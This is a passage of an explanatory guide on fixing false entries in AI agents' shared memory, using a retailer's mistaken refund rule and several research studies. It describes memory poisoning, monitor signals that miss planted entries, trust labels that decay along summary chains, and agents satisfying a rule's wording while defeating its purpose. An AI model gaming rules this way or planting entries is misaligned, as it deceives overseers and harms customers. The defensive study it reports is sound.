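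The lamp claim doesn't meet the new conditions, so Rule 4 still sends it to the manager. Because the program checks the exception only after Rule 4 applies, the exception can't affect cases that other rules handle. If the employee later adds another exception to Rule 4, the program tries the flood exception first, so the table claim keeps its answer. Again, the new exception only has to exclude the lamp claim. So one comparison is enough to keep the answers to all stored cases unchanged, however many rules there are.

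The comparison protects only the stored cases. If the employee had picked "the product is a table" as the only condition, the lamp claim would still have passed, but the agents would then have paid for every unwanted table without approval. The same exception may also have to be added in several places, because each one applies only under its own rule. A language model reads a rule and its exceptions together as text instead of working through them in a fixed order, so the guarantee holds only if ordinary code applies them, as in Agent Gym.

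An operator who keeps rules in prose can also store a case with each exception, as in "Except flood-damaged stock under $500, 4–10 May (for example, the $300 table, 5 May)." The next editor can then test a change against that case.

### Correction by a model

A model can look for errors itself during consolidation. In Anthropic's Pokémon Red demonstration, the model checked the notes against the session log and corrected one that put a building on the wrong side of a mountain. According to Qubit's account, that note did so much damage because the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from west to east, and the building stands near the western entrance.

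The agent used the building as a landmark, so each time it came out, it thought it was already past the cave. After its third fall from the one-way ledge, it walked back to the previous city. With the corrected note, the agent went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City, on the far side, in just under 2,000 steps.

Only the notes changed between the two attempts, which strengthens the comparison, and the agent's route fits the explanation. But the published accounts describe only one attempt with each version of the notes, both run by the company that sells the feature. A second attempt with the false note might have succeeded by luck. The mistake was also easy to detect and correct, because the log contained the true location and relying on the false one had bad consequences in the game within minutes. The demonstration shows that a consolidation pass can find and repair a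 false entry, but it doesn't measure how often passes find errors or how many correct entries they spoil.

That count matters because a store usually has far more correct entries than wrong ones. Let N be the number of entries, E the number that are wrong, c the share of wrong entries that a pass corrects, and h the share of correct entries that it damages. The pass leaves fewer errors than it found only if

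c · E > h · (N − E)

Suppose 20 of 10,000 entries are wrong and the pass corrects half of them. It removes ten errors, but it does more harm than good if it damages more than about one in a thousand of the 9,980 correct entries. With 300 wrong entries, the pass would remove 150 errors and could damage up to one correct entry in 65 before the store got worse. Rewriting a whole store therefore makes more sense when it has many errors. For a store that is mostly correct, the operator risks less by having the model propose individual changes.

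The evidence available to the pass also limits what it can correct. A dream in Anthropic's service reads at most 100 past sessions, a quarter of the retailer's daily total. If session 2217 isn't among them, the model won't read the manager's message. It might instead read about several unquestioned refunds that agents paid under the false rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, a dream also replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and at the retailer the latest value could be the false one.

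Cost is another reason to be selective. Anthropic charges for a dream by the amount of text the model processes, which grows roughly with the number and length of the sessions. Qubit reports that the researchers recommend checking some notes more often than others, particularly those that go out of date easily or that the model uses a lot.

### Which corrections need a person

A model can reasonably correct an entry without approval if a passage in the log clearly shows what the entry should say, a mistake would do little harm, and the old version remains available. Examples include the side of a mountain on which a building stands and the retailer's notes on search terms. For entries about money, permissions or safety, a person should approve the change before agents read it. The same applies when a model wants to alter something that an employee wrote, or when its only evidence is that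 agents have acted on a claim without complaint.

A log may not be enough to correct an entry, even when the log is complete and accurate. For the refund rule, the log of session 2217 proves that the manager suspended the approval requirement for a week, but not that the manager was entitled to do so. A model that compares the entry with the log would restore the words "flood-damaged" and "this week", and the entry would then match the log. If company policy allows only the finance department to change the limit, the corrected entry would still be wrong, and a reviewer who knows the policy would have to reject it.

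A dream runs as its own session, and Anthropic's service keeps the transcript, so the reviewer can check which logs the model opened before it changed entry 831, as well as the finished text. The operator can also instruct a dream to leave certain content unchanged, but such instructions guide the model without locking the text. It is safer to keep the official refund limits in a separate store that the dream isn't given.

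## Testing whether a correction changes behaviour

Entry 831 now gives the retailer's correct limit of $50, but agents may go on paying $180 refunds without approval. The entry is one of many texts in the model's input and may have little effect on its output. In an experiment in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), retrieval gave an agent the correct, latest value in 55 difficult test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval barely changed that share.

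An outdated statement can also keep influencing an agent after it has been replaced. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that recognise the newer memory but still lean towards the older one. According to *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), an agent can answer wrongly even when the system correctly identifies which memories are current, if the system presents them in a form the model doesn't use. The operator therefore has to test the agent's behaviour as well as check the corrected text.

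### What happens when researchers damage the store

Zhao and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested how much an agent's decisions causally depend on the stored experience it is given, which they call experience faithfulness. They damaged the experience, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the agent's results changed.

They did this with four existing systems. ExpeL builds its store in advance and gives the agent both logs and lessons. Dynamic Cheatsheet also provides both, but updates its store as the agent works. ReasoningBank keeps only lessons, and G-Memory serves a team of agents. The nine test environments included factual questions, mathematics, household chores in a text-based simulation, and tasks on websites. They name 13 models, six closed and seven from the open Qwen3 family, which matches the count in the paper's abstract. The methods section gives the number as 10, which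 is probably left over from an earlier draft. Not every model ran in every system.

Agents depended heavily on logs. In the household simulation, a G-Memory team built on the largest Qwen3 model completed 78.4% of its tasks. Replacing its reference logs with logs of unrelated tasks lowered this to 47.8%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in logs the agents had collected themselves reduced success from 75.4% to 47.0%.

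Damaging the lessons usually made little difference. The same Qwen3 team still completed 77.6% of its tasks when its lessons were meaningless symbols. On one set of factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 with intact lessons and between 47 and 56 with damaged ones. Larger models did better overall but were no more sensitive to the content of their lessons, even in ExpeL, where they had written the lessons themselves.

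The logs might have distracted the agents from the lessons, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which has no logs. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of website tasks, but garbling them or replacing them with symbols or irrelevant sentences had little effect and sometimes raised success. The agents apparently benefited from having a block of advice in the input, whatever it contained.

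Even the logs had little effect on accuracy on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. This table gives the percentage of questions that an ExpeL agent with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered exactly correctly, out of 100 from each set.

| Change to the stored experience | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 48 |
| Logs emptied, heading kept | 65 | 43 |
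| Steps of the logs shuffled | 63 | 46 |
| Logs from unrelated tasks | 63 | 47 |
| Lessons emptied, heading kept | 63 | 47 |
| Lessons garbled | 64 | 44 |
| Lessons on unrelated subjects | 65 | 45 |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 64 | 45 |

With only 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of almost ten points either way. The table therefore rules out a large effect but not a small one.

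### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues first blame the lessons, many of which are too vague to guide a decision. One example they give is a lesson to add context when a search keeps returning unrelated results, which a capable model would probably do anyway.

Some lessons made the agent fail. The researchers examined website tasks that the agent completed without lessons but failed with them. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the lessons distracted the agent from its goal in 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the website. In the rest, the agent trusted an outdated assumption about the site or jumped to a conclusion because earlier cases suggested it. Gemini 2.5 Flash made these two mistakes more often.

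In one of these cases a customer asks how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent with lessons follows advice not to open an order's details if the total is visible, and answers $2,126.32. The agent without lessons opens an order and answers $365.42, which the paper counts as correct. But the $365.42 order is dated May 2023 in another of the paper's examples, so it can't have been cancelled in 2022. The case is therefore better evidence that automatic marking can be wrong than that lessons can mislead an agent.

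The second proposed cause is how the model processes its input. The researchers estimated the influence of each part of the input from gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in that part. Lessons had little influence in every layer of the Qwen3 models they examined. Logs had a moderate and steady influence, and the agent's own latest steps dominated the later layers. The researchers approximated the standard method to save computation, so this result supports the other experiments but wouldn't prove much alone.

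The third cause is the task. If a model learned enough in training to answer a question, its store adds little, so damaging the store has little effect. Zhao and colleagues explain the two question sets in the table this way. The retailer would therefore learn almost nothing from testing easy cases. An agent that would refer a $5,000 refund to a manager even without a rule will also do so with a corrected one.

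### What the averages can hide

Most of these results are average success rates, which can stay the same while individual decisions change. Suppose agents handle 80 of 100 refund requests correctly both before and after an edit. The edit may have changed nothing, or it may have fixed 15 cases and broken 15 others. An agent can also reach the same result through different steps. So an unchanged average doesn't prove that an agent ignored its lessons.

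The researchers damaged lessons by emptying them, garbling them or swapping them for irrelevant ones, but they didn't replace a true instruction with a plausible false one. In their printed example of a garbled lesson, error codes replace a few words, but the advice is still easy to understand. An agent could ignore that kind of damage and still obey a clear sentence that states the wrong refund limit.

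### Ignored lessons and copied errors

Stored lessons did more visible damage in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026). Agents practised on 50 tasks in each of ten rounds and then attempted unseen tasks with the store frozen. This table averages the results across all nine combinations of three models and three sets of tasks.

| What the store keeps | Success on new tasks |
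|---|---|
| Nothing | about 41% |
| Logs | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Logs and lessons | 49.3% |
| Logs, from which the agent may draw a temporary lesson for each task | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates this result, since on average all four kinds of store beat having none. But adding permanent lessons to the logs reduced success. In a more direct comparison, agents wrote lessons for the current task and either discarded them afterwards or kept them for later tasks. Discarding worked better in all four settings. The gap was largest for Llama 4 Scout on household tasks, where success was 54.7% with discarded lessons and 26.7% with kept ones. In the other three settings, it was between 3 and 12 percentage points.

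Wang and colleagues use the term "error reproduction" for a cycle in which a model relearns a deleted false rule from logs of the actions that the rule caused. This could also happen to the retailer.

Their direct evidence for the cycle is weak. They flagged a lesson as suspect if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower when they retrieved it. In most settings, lessons drawn from logs in which an agent had seen a flagged lesson were flagged more often. However, a good lesson might be flagged because agents retrieve it for hard tasks. The researchers call the association descriptive, and they lack the group sizes needed to judge how much of it is due to chance.

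They also tested false advice directly by having GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills, one correct and one with an incorrect rule. Another model then attempted 30 tasks that involved using apps. It completed roughly 12 tasks (40%) with the correct skills, 7 (23%) with no skills and 6 (20%) with the incorrect ones. The difference of about one task between incorrect skills and none could easily be chance.

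An agent can ignore some lessons and copy errors from others because only some lessons add information the model lacks. A model doesn't need an entry to search carefully, but it can't apply the retailer's refund limit unless the limit is in its input. A false limit is also easy to act on. This fits the distortion experiment by Jiang and colleagues, described above, in which models usually quoted the false record when they answered wrongly.

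Errors can also reach an agent through logs. Suppose an agent handling a $180 request retrieves the corrected entry 831 along with three logs from the previous week, in which agents paid similar refunds without asking. Zhao and colleagues found that agents rely more on logs than on lessons, so this one may ignore the corrected entry and copy the error in the logs. The retailer should keep those logs for investigators but exclude them from retrieval.

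### The before-and-after test

To test whether the correction works, the retailer can run the same requests with the old entry, the new entry and no entry. The runs with no entry show what the agent does by default. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) describes a similar way to find faults in memory systems, by changing or deleting one memory in an isolated copy of the store and repeating the same question.

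1. An employee collects past refund requests and has someone who knows the policy write down the right action for each. Most should be cases that the old entry got wrong, and some should lie close to the limit, such as $49 and $51.
2. A programmer makes three copies of the store. One contains the old entry, one the new entry and one neither. The third copy must also lack any other entry or log that supports the old rule, or the agent can still learn the rule from there.
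3. The programmer replaces the payment system with a dummy, so that the test doesn't pay anyone. The model, the system instruction and the tools stay the same throughout.
4. The agent handles every request once with each copy, in a fresh session that can't write to the store. The software records which entries the agent retrieved and what it did.
5. The employee compares the actions request by request as well as on average.
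6. The agent then handles unrelated requests with the old and new copies, to reveal side effects.

The three rates of wrong refunds can form several patterns. These figures are invented:

| Old entry | New entry | No entry | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 25% | The correction works, and the new text helps |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | Removing the false rule helped, but the new text adds nothing |
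| 40% | 40% | 40% | The entry makes no difference, so the cause lies elsewhere |
| 40% | 35% | 10% | The new text still misleads the agent |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | The cases are too easy to test the entry |

Without the third condition, the retailer might take the second pattern as proof that agents follow the new rule. If the retailer sees the third pattern, it should check the retrieval records first, because the test can't show whether an agent would follow an entry it never received.

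Some of the unrelated requests should be close to the corrected subject, because an agent that has just learned to ask about refunds above $50 might start asking about a $20 refund or an exchange too. Others should have nothing to do with refunds, such as requests about a lost parcel or a change of address.

The retailer should repeat the test after the next consolidation pass, because corrections don't always last. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory wrongly placed it in the bathroom when it was in the kitchen. One update corrected the location, but a later update made it wrong again, although the agent hadn't moved. Another false claim, about the contents of a pot, survived several updates even though the agent repeatedly saw that the pot was empty.

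### How many runs the test needs

A small test can mislead. If an agent pays wrongly in four of ten runs with the old entry and two of ten with the new one, the difference may be luck. The number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of wrong refunds with the old entry, p₂ is the rate with the new one, and p̄ is their average. The value of z_α depends on how often the retailer will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 at the usual 5% level, counting differences in either direction. The value of z_β depends on power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%.

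For a fall from 40% to 20%, p̄ is 0.30. The first term in the brackets is 1.96 × √0.42, or 1.270, and the second is 0.84 × √0.40, or about 0.532. The square of their sum is 3.25, and dividing by 0.20², or 0.04, gives a little over 81. The retailer therefore needs 82 runs per condition, or 246 for all three copies of the store. Its agents normally handle 400 sessions a day, so they can complete these runs in less than a day.

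| Rate with the old entry | Rate with the new entry | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 22 |
| 40% | 10% | 32 |
| 40% | 20% | 82 |
| 40% | 30% | 356 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,141 |

The last row applies to side effects. If agents mishandle 2% of unrelated requests and the correction doubles that rate, the retailer needs more than a thousand runs with each entry to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A clean result from fifty unrelated requests rules out only serious damage. Since the retailer can't test everything on that scale, it should choose requests where a side effect would be expensive.

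The formula assumes independent runs, so 82 different requests are better than 20 requests run about four times each. Running the same requests in every condition usually gives the same statistical power with somewhat fewer runs, because the retailer can compare each request's results across conditions.

Patchy retrieval has the opposite effect. Suppose agents retrieve entry 831 in only half of the runs and pay wrongly in 10% of the others. If wrong payments fall from 40% to 20% in the runs where agents read the entry, the overall rate falls only from 25% to 15%, which takes about 250 runs per condition to detect. The retailer can avoid this by placing the entry directly in the model's input for the main test and checking separately how often the search finds it.

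### When an agent retrieves a rule and doesn't follow it

If you find in the records that agents received the new limit and still paid refunds above it, the easiest remedy is to rewrite the entry. Zhao and colleagues recommend that lessons describe their context, fit the task and lead to an action. For example, the policy "Refunds above $50 need a manager's approval" could become "Before you call the refund tool, check the amount. If it is above $50, send the request to a manager and wait for the answer", which tells the agent what to do and when. The researchers also suggest supplying a lesson when the agent needs it instead of always at the start.

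The retailer could also add a log in which an agent forwards a $180 request to a manager, waits, and pays after the reply. This is promising because agents rely on logs, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether adding a log makes an agent follow a lesson it had ignored. An agent might copy irrelevant details from a log, so two or three logs involving different products are safer than one.

The strongest remedy is to enforce the rule in code. In *ZORO*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in part for coding agents, whose users often keep standing rules in a text file. The team interviewed ten experienced programmers, who valued such files but couldn't tell which rules worked. One had told his agent in several places not to query the database directly, but it kept trying to.

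ZORO is an add-on that attaches rules to the steps of a task:

1. The agent drafts a plan. A language model adds the relevant rules to each step, and the user can change them.
2. The user decides how strictly each rule applies. It can serve as a reminder, require written evidence from the agent, or require a test as well.
3. When the agent tries to mark a step as complete, a program checks whether it has submitted the required evidence. If not, the program refuses and lists the missing rules.
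4. The user reads the evidence and adds notes where a rule had the wrong effect.
5. A language model proposes new wording based on the notes, and the user accepts, edits or rejects it.

Ma and colleagues tested the first three steps in 36 sessions, with nine programming tasks under four conditions. The agent was Cline with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two software engineers marked the results independently and counted a rule as followed only if the agent never broke it during the session.

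| Condition | Rules followed | Features completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in a text file | 51% | 64% |
| The same, and the agent marks steps as complete | 55% | 65% |
| Rules also attached to the steps | 68% | 61% |
| Evidence also required | 80% | 77% |

Attaching the rules to steps helped about as much as requiring evidence. The retailer could therefore benefit just from placing its refund rule next to the refund step. The differences in completed features were not statistically significant.

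Enforcement helped most with rules about how the agent should work, such as asking before it installs a package. Agents followed 35% of these rules with a text file and 87% with the full system. The gain was smaller for rules about the code itself, from 59% to 75%, perhaps because an agent can pick up many of those conventions from existing code. The refund rule belongs to the first group because it requires the agent to stop and ask.

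The researchers wrote both test programs and all the rules, and ran each task once per condition, so the exact percentages may not hold for other work. The full system also used about four times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for, so an operator would want to reserve it for important rules.

Even with enforcement, agents broke a fifth of the rules, often by exploiting vague wording. One rule required the screen to show changes without the user having to refresh the page, so the agent wrote code that reloaded the page automatically. This complied with the rule's wording, but a reload can lose the user's place, which the rule was meant to prevent.

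In a separate study of whether rewriting rules helps, twelve experienced programmers each completed two tasks with ZORO. Of the 56 rules they used in both tasks, the agent applied 13 wrongly in the first. After the participants refined those 13, the agent applied 12 of them correctly in the second. This is close to a before-and-after test of corrections, but the second task was different and no group kept the old wording, so some of the rules might have worked the second time even without the changes.

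In ZORO, the agent writes the evidence itself, and in the documented command it even enters the test result. The program checks that the agent has submitted the evidence, but this doesn't guarantee that the evidence is true. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest ordinary automatic checks wherever a rule doesn't need a language model's judgement.

The retailer's refund limit is such a rule. If its payment program requires an approval number and checks it against the managers' own records, which agents can't edit, it will reject an invented number. To find out whether agents still promise refunds too early, the retailer would have to test them on conversations where they might do so and have someone read the replies.

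## Sharing one store among many agents

The retailer's payment program can check an approval number for every refund, whichever agent requests it. Most entries have no such check, so the damage from a mistake depends on how many agents read the store.

Suppose 5% of the 400 daily sessions retrieve the false refund rule. That makes 20 sessions a day, or 120 if the rule goes uncorrected for six days. If one of the forty agents had kept the rule in a private store, only that agent's ten daily sessions could have retrieved it. At the same rate, about three sessions would have retrieved it over the six days.

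Let S be the number of sessions a day, spread evenly over n agents. If k of those agents can read the entry, a share f of their sessions retrieves it, and it stands for t days, the number of affected sessions is

A = S · f · t · k/n

| Where the false rule is | Agents that can read it | Sessions affected in six days | Copies to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store for all forty agents | 40 | 120 | 1 |
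| One of four team stores | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| One agent's private store | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All forty private stores | 40 | 120 | 40 |

The case in the last row can occur because all the agents run on the same model and read the same confusing policy page, so each may separately draw the same wrong lesson. Private stores then prevent none of the damage and make the repair much slower. At five minutes a copy, forty repairs take more than three hours. The copies will also differ in wording, so a search for one phrase will miss others. One agent may have written "Small refunds are automatic" and another "Don't ask a manager about anything below $500". If the employee overlooks four copies, two sessions a day will still retrieve the rule.

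Useful lessons spread in the same way. When a courier changes its claims form, forty agents that share a store can all learn of the change from one rejected claim. With private stores, each agent may have to submit the old form and have it rejected.

The six days in the table apply to a retailer that finds mistakes through a regular review. If it finds them only when somebody notices a wrong payment, sharing also shortens the time to discovery. Suppose a manager notices the problem in one affected session out of 20. On average, 20 sessions are then affected before anyone finds the rule, whether it is shared or private. Those 20 sessions take one day with the shared store and 40 days with one agent's private store.

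### Dividing the store

Most operators can choose something between one common store and a private store for each agent. Anthropic's documentation recommends several stores when parts of the memory have different owners or access rules. One such arrangement, described earlier, pairs a read-only common store with private notes. Another gives each customer, team or project its own store but uses the same agent configuration for all of them.

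Giving each customer a separate store limits what that customer can influence. If a customer claims that refunds under $500 are automatic and the agent writes this down, only later sessions with the same customer will retrieve it. Team stores are a compromise, because errors and good lessons both reach ten agents instead of forty. Separate stores contain errors only if agents have no other way to pass text to one another.

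The retailer could also make a store read-only once someone has reviewed it. Anthropic suggests doing this when a store has outgrown its purpose, and adding a new store for new content. The same arrangement would let a reviewer concentrate on the new store, because agents could no longer change the old one.

With separate stores, useful lessons stay private unless someone moves them. An operator therefore needs a promotion step, which moves an entry from private notes to the common store. The agent can propose the entry, and a person or a program can check it. Once an entry is promoted, a mistake in it could affect 120 sessions instead of three.

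### Who has authority over an entry

Two agents may change the same entry in a shared store at once. The hash check described earlier prevents one edit from silently erasing another, but Anthropic's documentation describes it for edits that people or programs send directly to the service. It mentions no such check for agents, which write with ordinary file tools. It is safer to give each file one writer. Agents 12 and 31 could each keep a file about the courier's claims form, and an employee or a consolidation pass could merge the two.

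Even a perfect check for simultaneous edits wouldn't settle a disagreement between agents about what is true. An agent could open the latest version of an entry, replace a true statement with a false one, and save it without triggering a conflict.

If the operator always kept the newest statement, the false refund rule would replace the policy it contradicted, because the rule was newer. Counting how many agents agree is no more reliable in a shared store. If thirty agents read one false entry and repeat it in their own notes, the store contains thirty-one statements, all from one source. Agreement is better evidence when the agents reached the same conclusion separately, and sharing makes that harder to establish.

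It is more reliable to decide in advance who may settle each subject:

| Subject | Who decides | What agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limits | Finance department | Read, and report a suspected mistake |
| Couriers' claims forms | Logistics team | Read, and propose a change |
| One customer's delivery preferences | That customer | Write in that customer's store |
| Search terms for products | No one in particular | Write freely |

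In Anthropic's service, read or write access applies to a whole store, so subjects with different access rules need separate stores. The operator can attach instructions of up to 4,096 characters to a store for a given session. For example, the store holding the agents' own notes could have this instruction: "If a note conflicts with the refund policy store, follow the policy and report the conflict." The model may not follow the instruction, but it can't overwrite the policy if the policy store is read-only.

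### Sessions that have already read the entry

A session that opened an entry before it was corrected may keep using the old text. In Anthropic's service, the model receives that text as the result of a tool call, and it stays in the session's history. The service syncs files across sessions that share a store, but a new version of a file doesn't replace text the model has already received.

Suppose an agent opens the refund rule at 9:02, an employee corrects it at 9:10, and the agent pays the refund at 9:25. Unless the agent reopens the file after the correction, it will apply the old $500 version.

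This problem grows with session length. If the retailer's 400 daily sessions last 15 minutes each and are spread over 24 hours, about four are running at any moment. Since 5% of sessions retrieve the rule, usually none of those four will have read it. If sessions lasted eight hours, about 133 would be running, and up to seven of them might have the old text.

The employee can search the logs for sessions that opened the entry, then stop those sessions or send them the new limit. The retailer could also tell agents to check the limit again immediately before making a payment. An agent that has the old text may write a new entry based on it after the correction, so the search for derived entries should include sessions that were still running when the correction was made.

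### Entries that someone plants

The false refund rule was an honest mistake. In memory poisoning, someone deliberately gets a false or harmful entry into a store to influence later behaviour. A shared store makes this more serious because the entry can reach agents that had no contact with its source, days after the original session ended.

The retailer can keep strangers from writing to its store, but its own agents write notes about the custom messages, supplier documents and web pages they read. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examined whether a monitor that sees only the agent's tool calls can recognise harmful entries that result. One possible warning sign was an agent saving an entry and later sending an email. In all 37 successful attacks that this sign flagged, the agent had written the harmful entry with its own save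 tool. The agent had permission to write, so a rule about who may write would have accepted the entry.

The sign was a poor alarm because it also flagged 66.7% of harmless runs. If ten runs in a thousand were attacks and the sign flagged all ten, it would also flag about 660 of the 990 harmless runs, so only one alert in 67 would indicate an attack.

Leong found the same weakness in a related sign, an agent retrieving an entry before it sends an email. An earlier version of the paper recommended using this sign as a first filter, followed by a check on the recipient, but Leong has withdrawn that recommendation. The recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside addresses, and the two checks together still flagged 45%. Useful agents also consult their memory before they act, so the order of their actions is weak evidence of whether an entry is harmful.

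Checking text as it enters the store works better, but *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that such checks stop single, plainly false entries more reliably than entries that look harmless when written. An operator therefore also needs protection after an entry is stored.

### Signatures and sources

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) uses digital signatures to record where each entry came from, so that any later change can be detected. Each registered writer, such as an employee or an agent, has a secret key, which the software uses to compute a signature from the entry's text and provenance fields. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing even one character makes the check fail. The system also adds a hash of each signed entry to a log that it can only extend.

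A valid signature proves which writer saved an entry, but doesn't show what the writer had read. If agent 17 saves a summary of a stranger's document, the summary still carries agent 17's valid signature. MemLineage therefore also records the entry's parents, which are the texts in the agent's context when it wrote the entry.

Each entry has a trust label T, from 0 for trusted material such as a user's own instruction to 3 for outside content. Labels 1 and 2 are for entries derived from trusted and untrusted parents. For a new entry c with parents p, the system computes

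T(c) = max_p 1[w(p, c) > τ] · T(p)

The weight w(p, c), between 0 and 1, estimates how much the parent influenced the entry. The term in square brackets is 1 if the weight is above a threshold τ (tau) and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent writes a note based on the refund policy (label 0, weight 0.6) and a stranger's web page (label 3, weight 0.8). With a threshold of 0.3, both parents count, so the note gets the higher label, 3. If another agent summarises the note, the summary inherits the label, however many sessions later.

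Agents can still read such entries and use them to answer harmless questions. The restriction applies to sensitive actions such as payments. Before an agent takes one, a program checks the labels of the entries that support it, and can refuse the action or ask a person. The program can also check individual details. For example, a company might accept a payment's recipient from a verified bill but not from an outside to-do item. If the agent took the recipient from the to-do item, the program can substitute the one on the bill.

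The main test was a simulation without a language model. Fixed programs played the attacker and the agent, and Ouyang and Hou recorded whether the harmful action went ahead.

| Origin of the harmful entry | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writer with no registered key | Went ahead | Blocked | Blocked |
| Outside content saved under the agent's key | Went ahead | Went ahead | Blocked |
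| The agent's own summary of outside content | Went ahead | Went ahead | Blocked |

The table confirms that the rules work as designed when the program records every parent, but it doesn't measure how often real agents would be fooled. In small tests with real models, an agent summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in another. One model took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence. With MemLineage, it did so in none of 20, a result consistent with a true rate of up to 16%. A second model took the action in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none of 10 with MemLineage. A third never took it, even without a defence.

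Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking tests with an agent they had set up to trust whatever its tools returned. The agent made the attacker's payment in all six tests, both with no defence and with signatures alone. With MemLineage, it made none. When the program could replace false payment details, the agent also finished four of the six original tasks, compared with two without a defence. However, the researchers supplied the true bill details from the benchmark's answers, and a company would have to connect the program to its own verified records.

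Missing links are the system's main weakness. By default, the system trusts an entry if no parent has a weight above the threshold. The simplest version gives a weight of 1 to every text the agent has just retrieved, which rarely misses a link but labels many harmless notes as untrusted. A second model can estimate the weights more finely, but its estimates may shrink along a chain of summaries. In one simulated series, they started at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each step, reaching 0.22 at the fifth summary, which the system trusted because the threshold was 0.3. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but this also blocks legitimate actions, such as those based on an instruction a user has just saved directly.

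MemLineage's labels wouldn't have caught the retailer's original mistake. The agent got the $500 rule by misreading a real manager's message, which was a trusted source. A rule about individual details could have caught the mistake if the retailer had specified that only the official refund policy can authorise a payment without approval.

### Scoring the writers

An operator can also judge entries by their author's record. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a store that keeps a trust score for each agent and blocks an agent from writing or deleting when its score falls below 0.3. Consistent entries raise the score, and contradictory entries, flagged content or sudden bursts of writing lower it. After each such signal, the new score is

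t_new = t + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

Here t is the present score, n is the number of earlier signals, and δ (delta) is the size of the signal. Good signals add 0.01 to 0.02, and bad ones subtract 0.02 to 0.03. Because n is in the denominator, the score of an agent with a long history changes more slowly.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much harm an agent could do before losing write access. Agents start with a score of 1.0. If that is also the maximum, and the system flags every false entry at the full 0.03, a new agent loses access after 27 false entries. An agent with 100 good signals loses access after 53. The score therefore limits a long campaign much better than a single planted entry. The store records each entry's author, so the operator can find the agent's false entries and review them together.

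Bhardwaj tested the idea in a simulation with ten agents that each performed 200 operations. The honest agents ended with an average score of about 0.95, while an agent that planted false entries throughout ended at 0.048. In another run, an agent that behaved well for 100 operations before starting to plant false entries ended at 0.249, low enough to lose write access. No honest agent fell below the threshold.

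The simulation used a different formula from the one above. It scored each agent as α / (α + β), where α grows with good behaviour and β with bad. Agents started with α = 2 and β = 1, a score of 0.667. If each operation had added one to α or β, the agent that changed its behaviour would have ended at 102/203, or about 0.50, and could have kept writing. To produce the published result, the simulation must have weighted bad operations more heavily than good ones.

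A score is also only as reliable as the signals it is based on. The first agent to record a courier's new claims form contradicts every existing entry on the subject, so its score may fall even though it is right. Checking for contradictions would also miss a planted entry on a new subject, because there is nothing for it to contradict. At the retailer, where all the agents run on the same model, a low score may reflect the documents an agent had to read more than the agent itself.

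### Checking entries as they move

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks at the links that form when an entry passes from one agent to another through a store. The system it describes checks an entry when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent is about to reuse it.

Ordinary code gives each entry a risk score between 0 and 1, based on eight signals. The entry's origin and how it arrived make up 44% of the score. Other signals include claims that the entry has already been validated or instructions to prefer it. The system blocks retrieval at a score of 0.48 and promotion to shared memory at a lower score, 0.34. An entry that scores 0.40 can therefore stay in its author's private notes but not enter the shared store.

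After each task, the system also updates the trust value of every entry the agents used, adding 0.03 if the task succeeded and subtracting 0.05 if it failed. Promotion requires a trust value of at least 0.62, so an entry that starts at 0.70 becomes ineligible if the first two tasks that use it fail.

In most tests, eight agents, three of them controlled by an attacker, worked through 200 tasks in three rounds. One comparison isolated the benefit of checking at several points. It used a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, tested whether agents chose the right action in simulated apps, and averaged the results across four patterns of communication between agents.

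| Version | Tasks completed correctly | Honest agents' outputs that used a planted entry and failed |
|---|---|---|
| All four checks | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Check at retrieval only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All four checks, but no feedback on correct answers | 67.7% | 16.3% |

In another test, which used questions about long conversations, Xiong and colleagues removed one check at a time. Removing the promotion check did the most harm, lowering correct results from 73.6% to 60.0% and raising the rate of failures involving planted entries from 0.9% to 14.5%.

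The feedback in these tests came from the benchmarks' correct answers, and the last row of the table shows how much the system depends on that feedback. The retailer rarely learns right away whether an agent handled a refund correctly. If it counted every refund without a complaint as a success, the false $500 rule would gain trust each time an agent followed it.

The checks were also less effective in larger groups. They reduced failures involving planted entries from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents, and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50. The retailer's forty agents fall between these sizes. The test conditions were harsh, because the share of attackers stayed the same as the groups grew, but the results give little reason to expect near-total protection at the retailer's scale.

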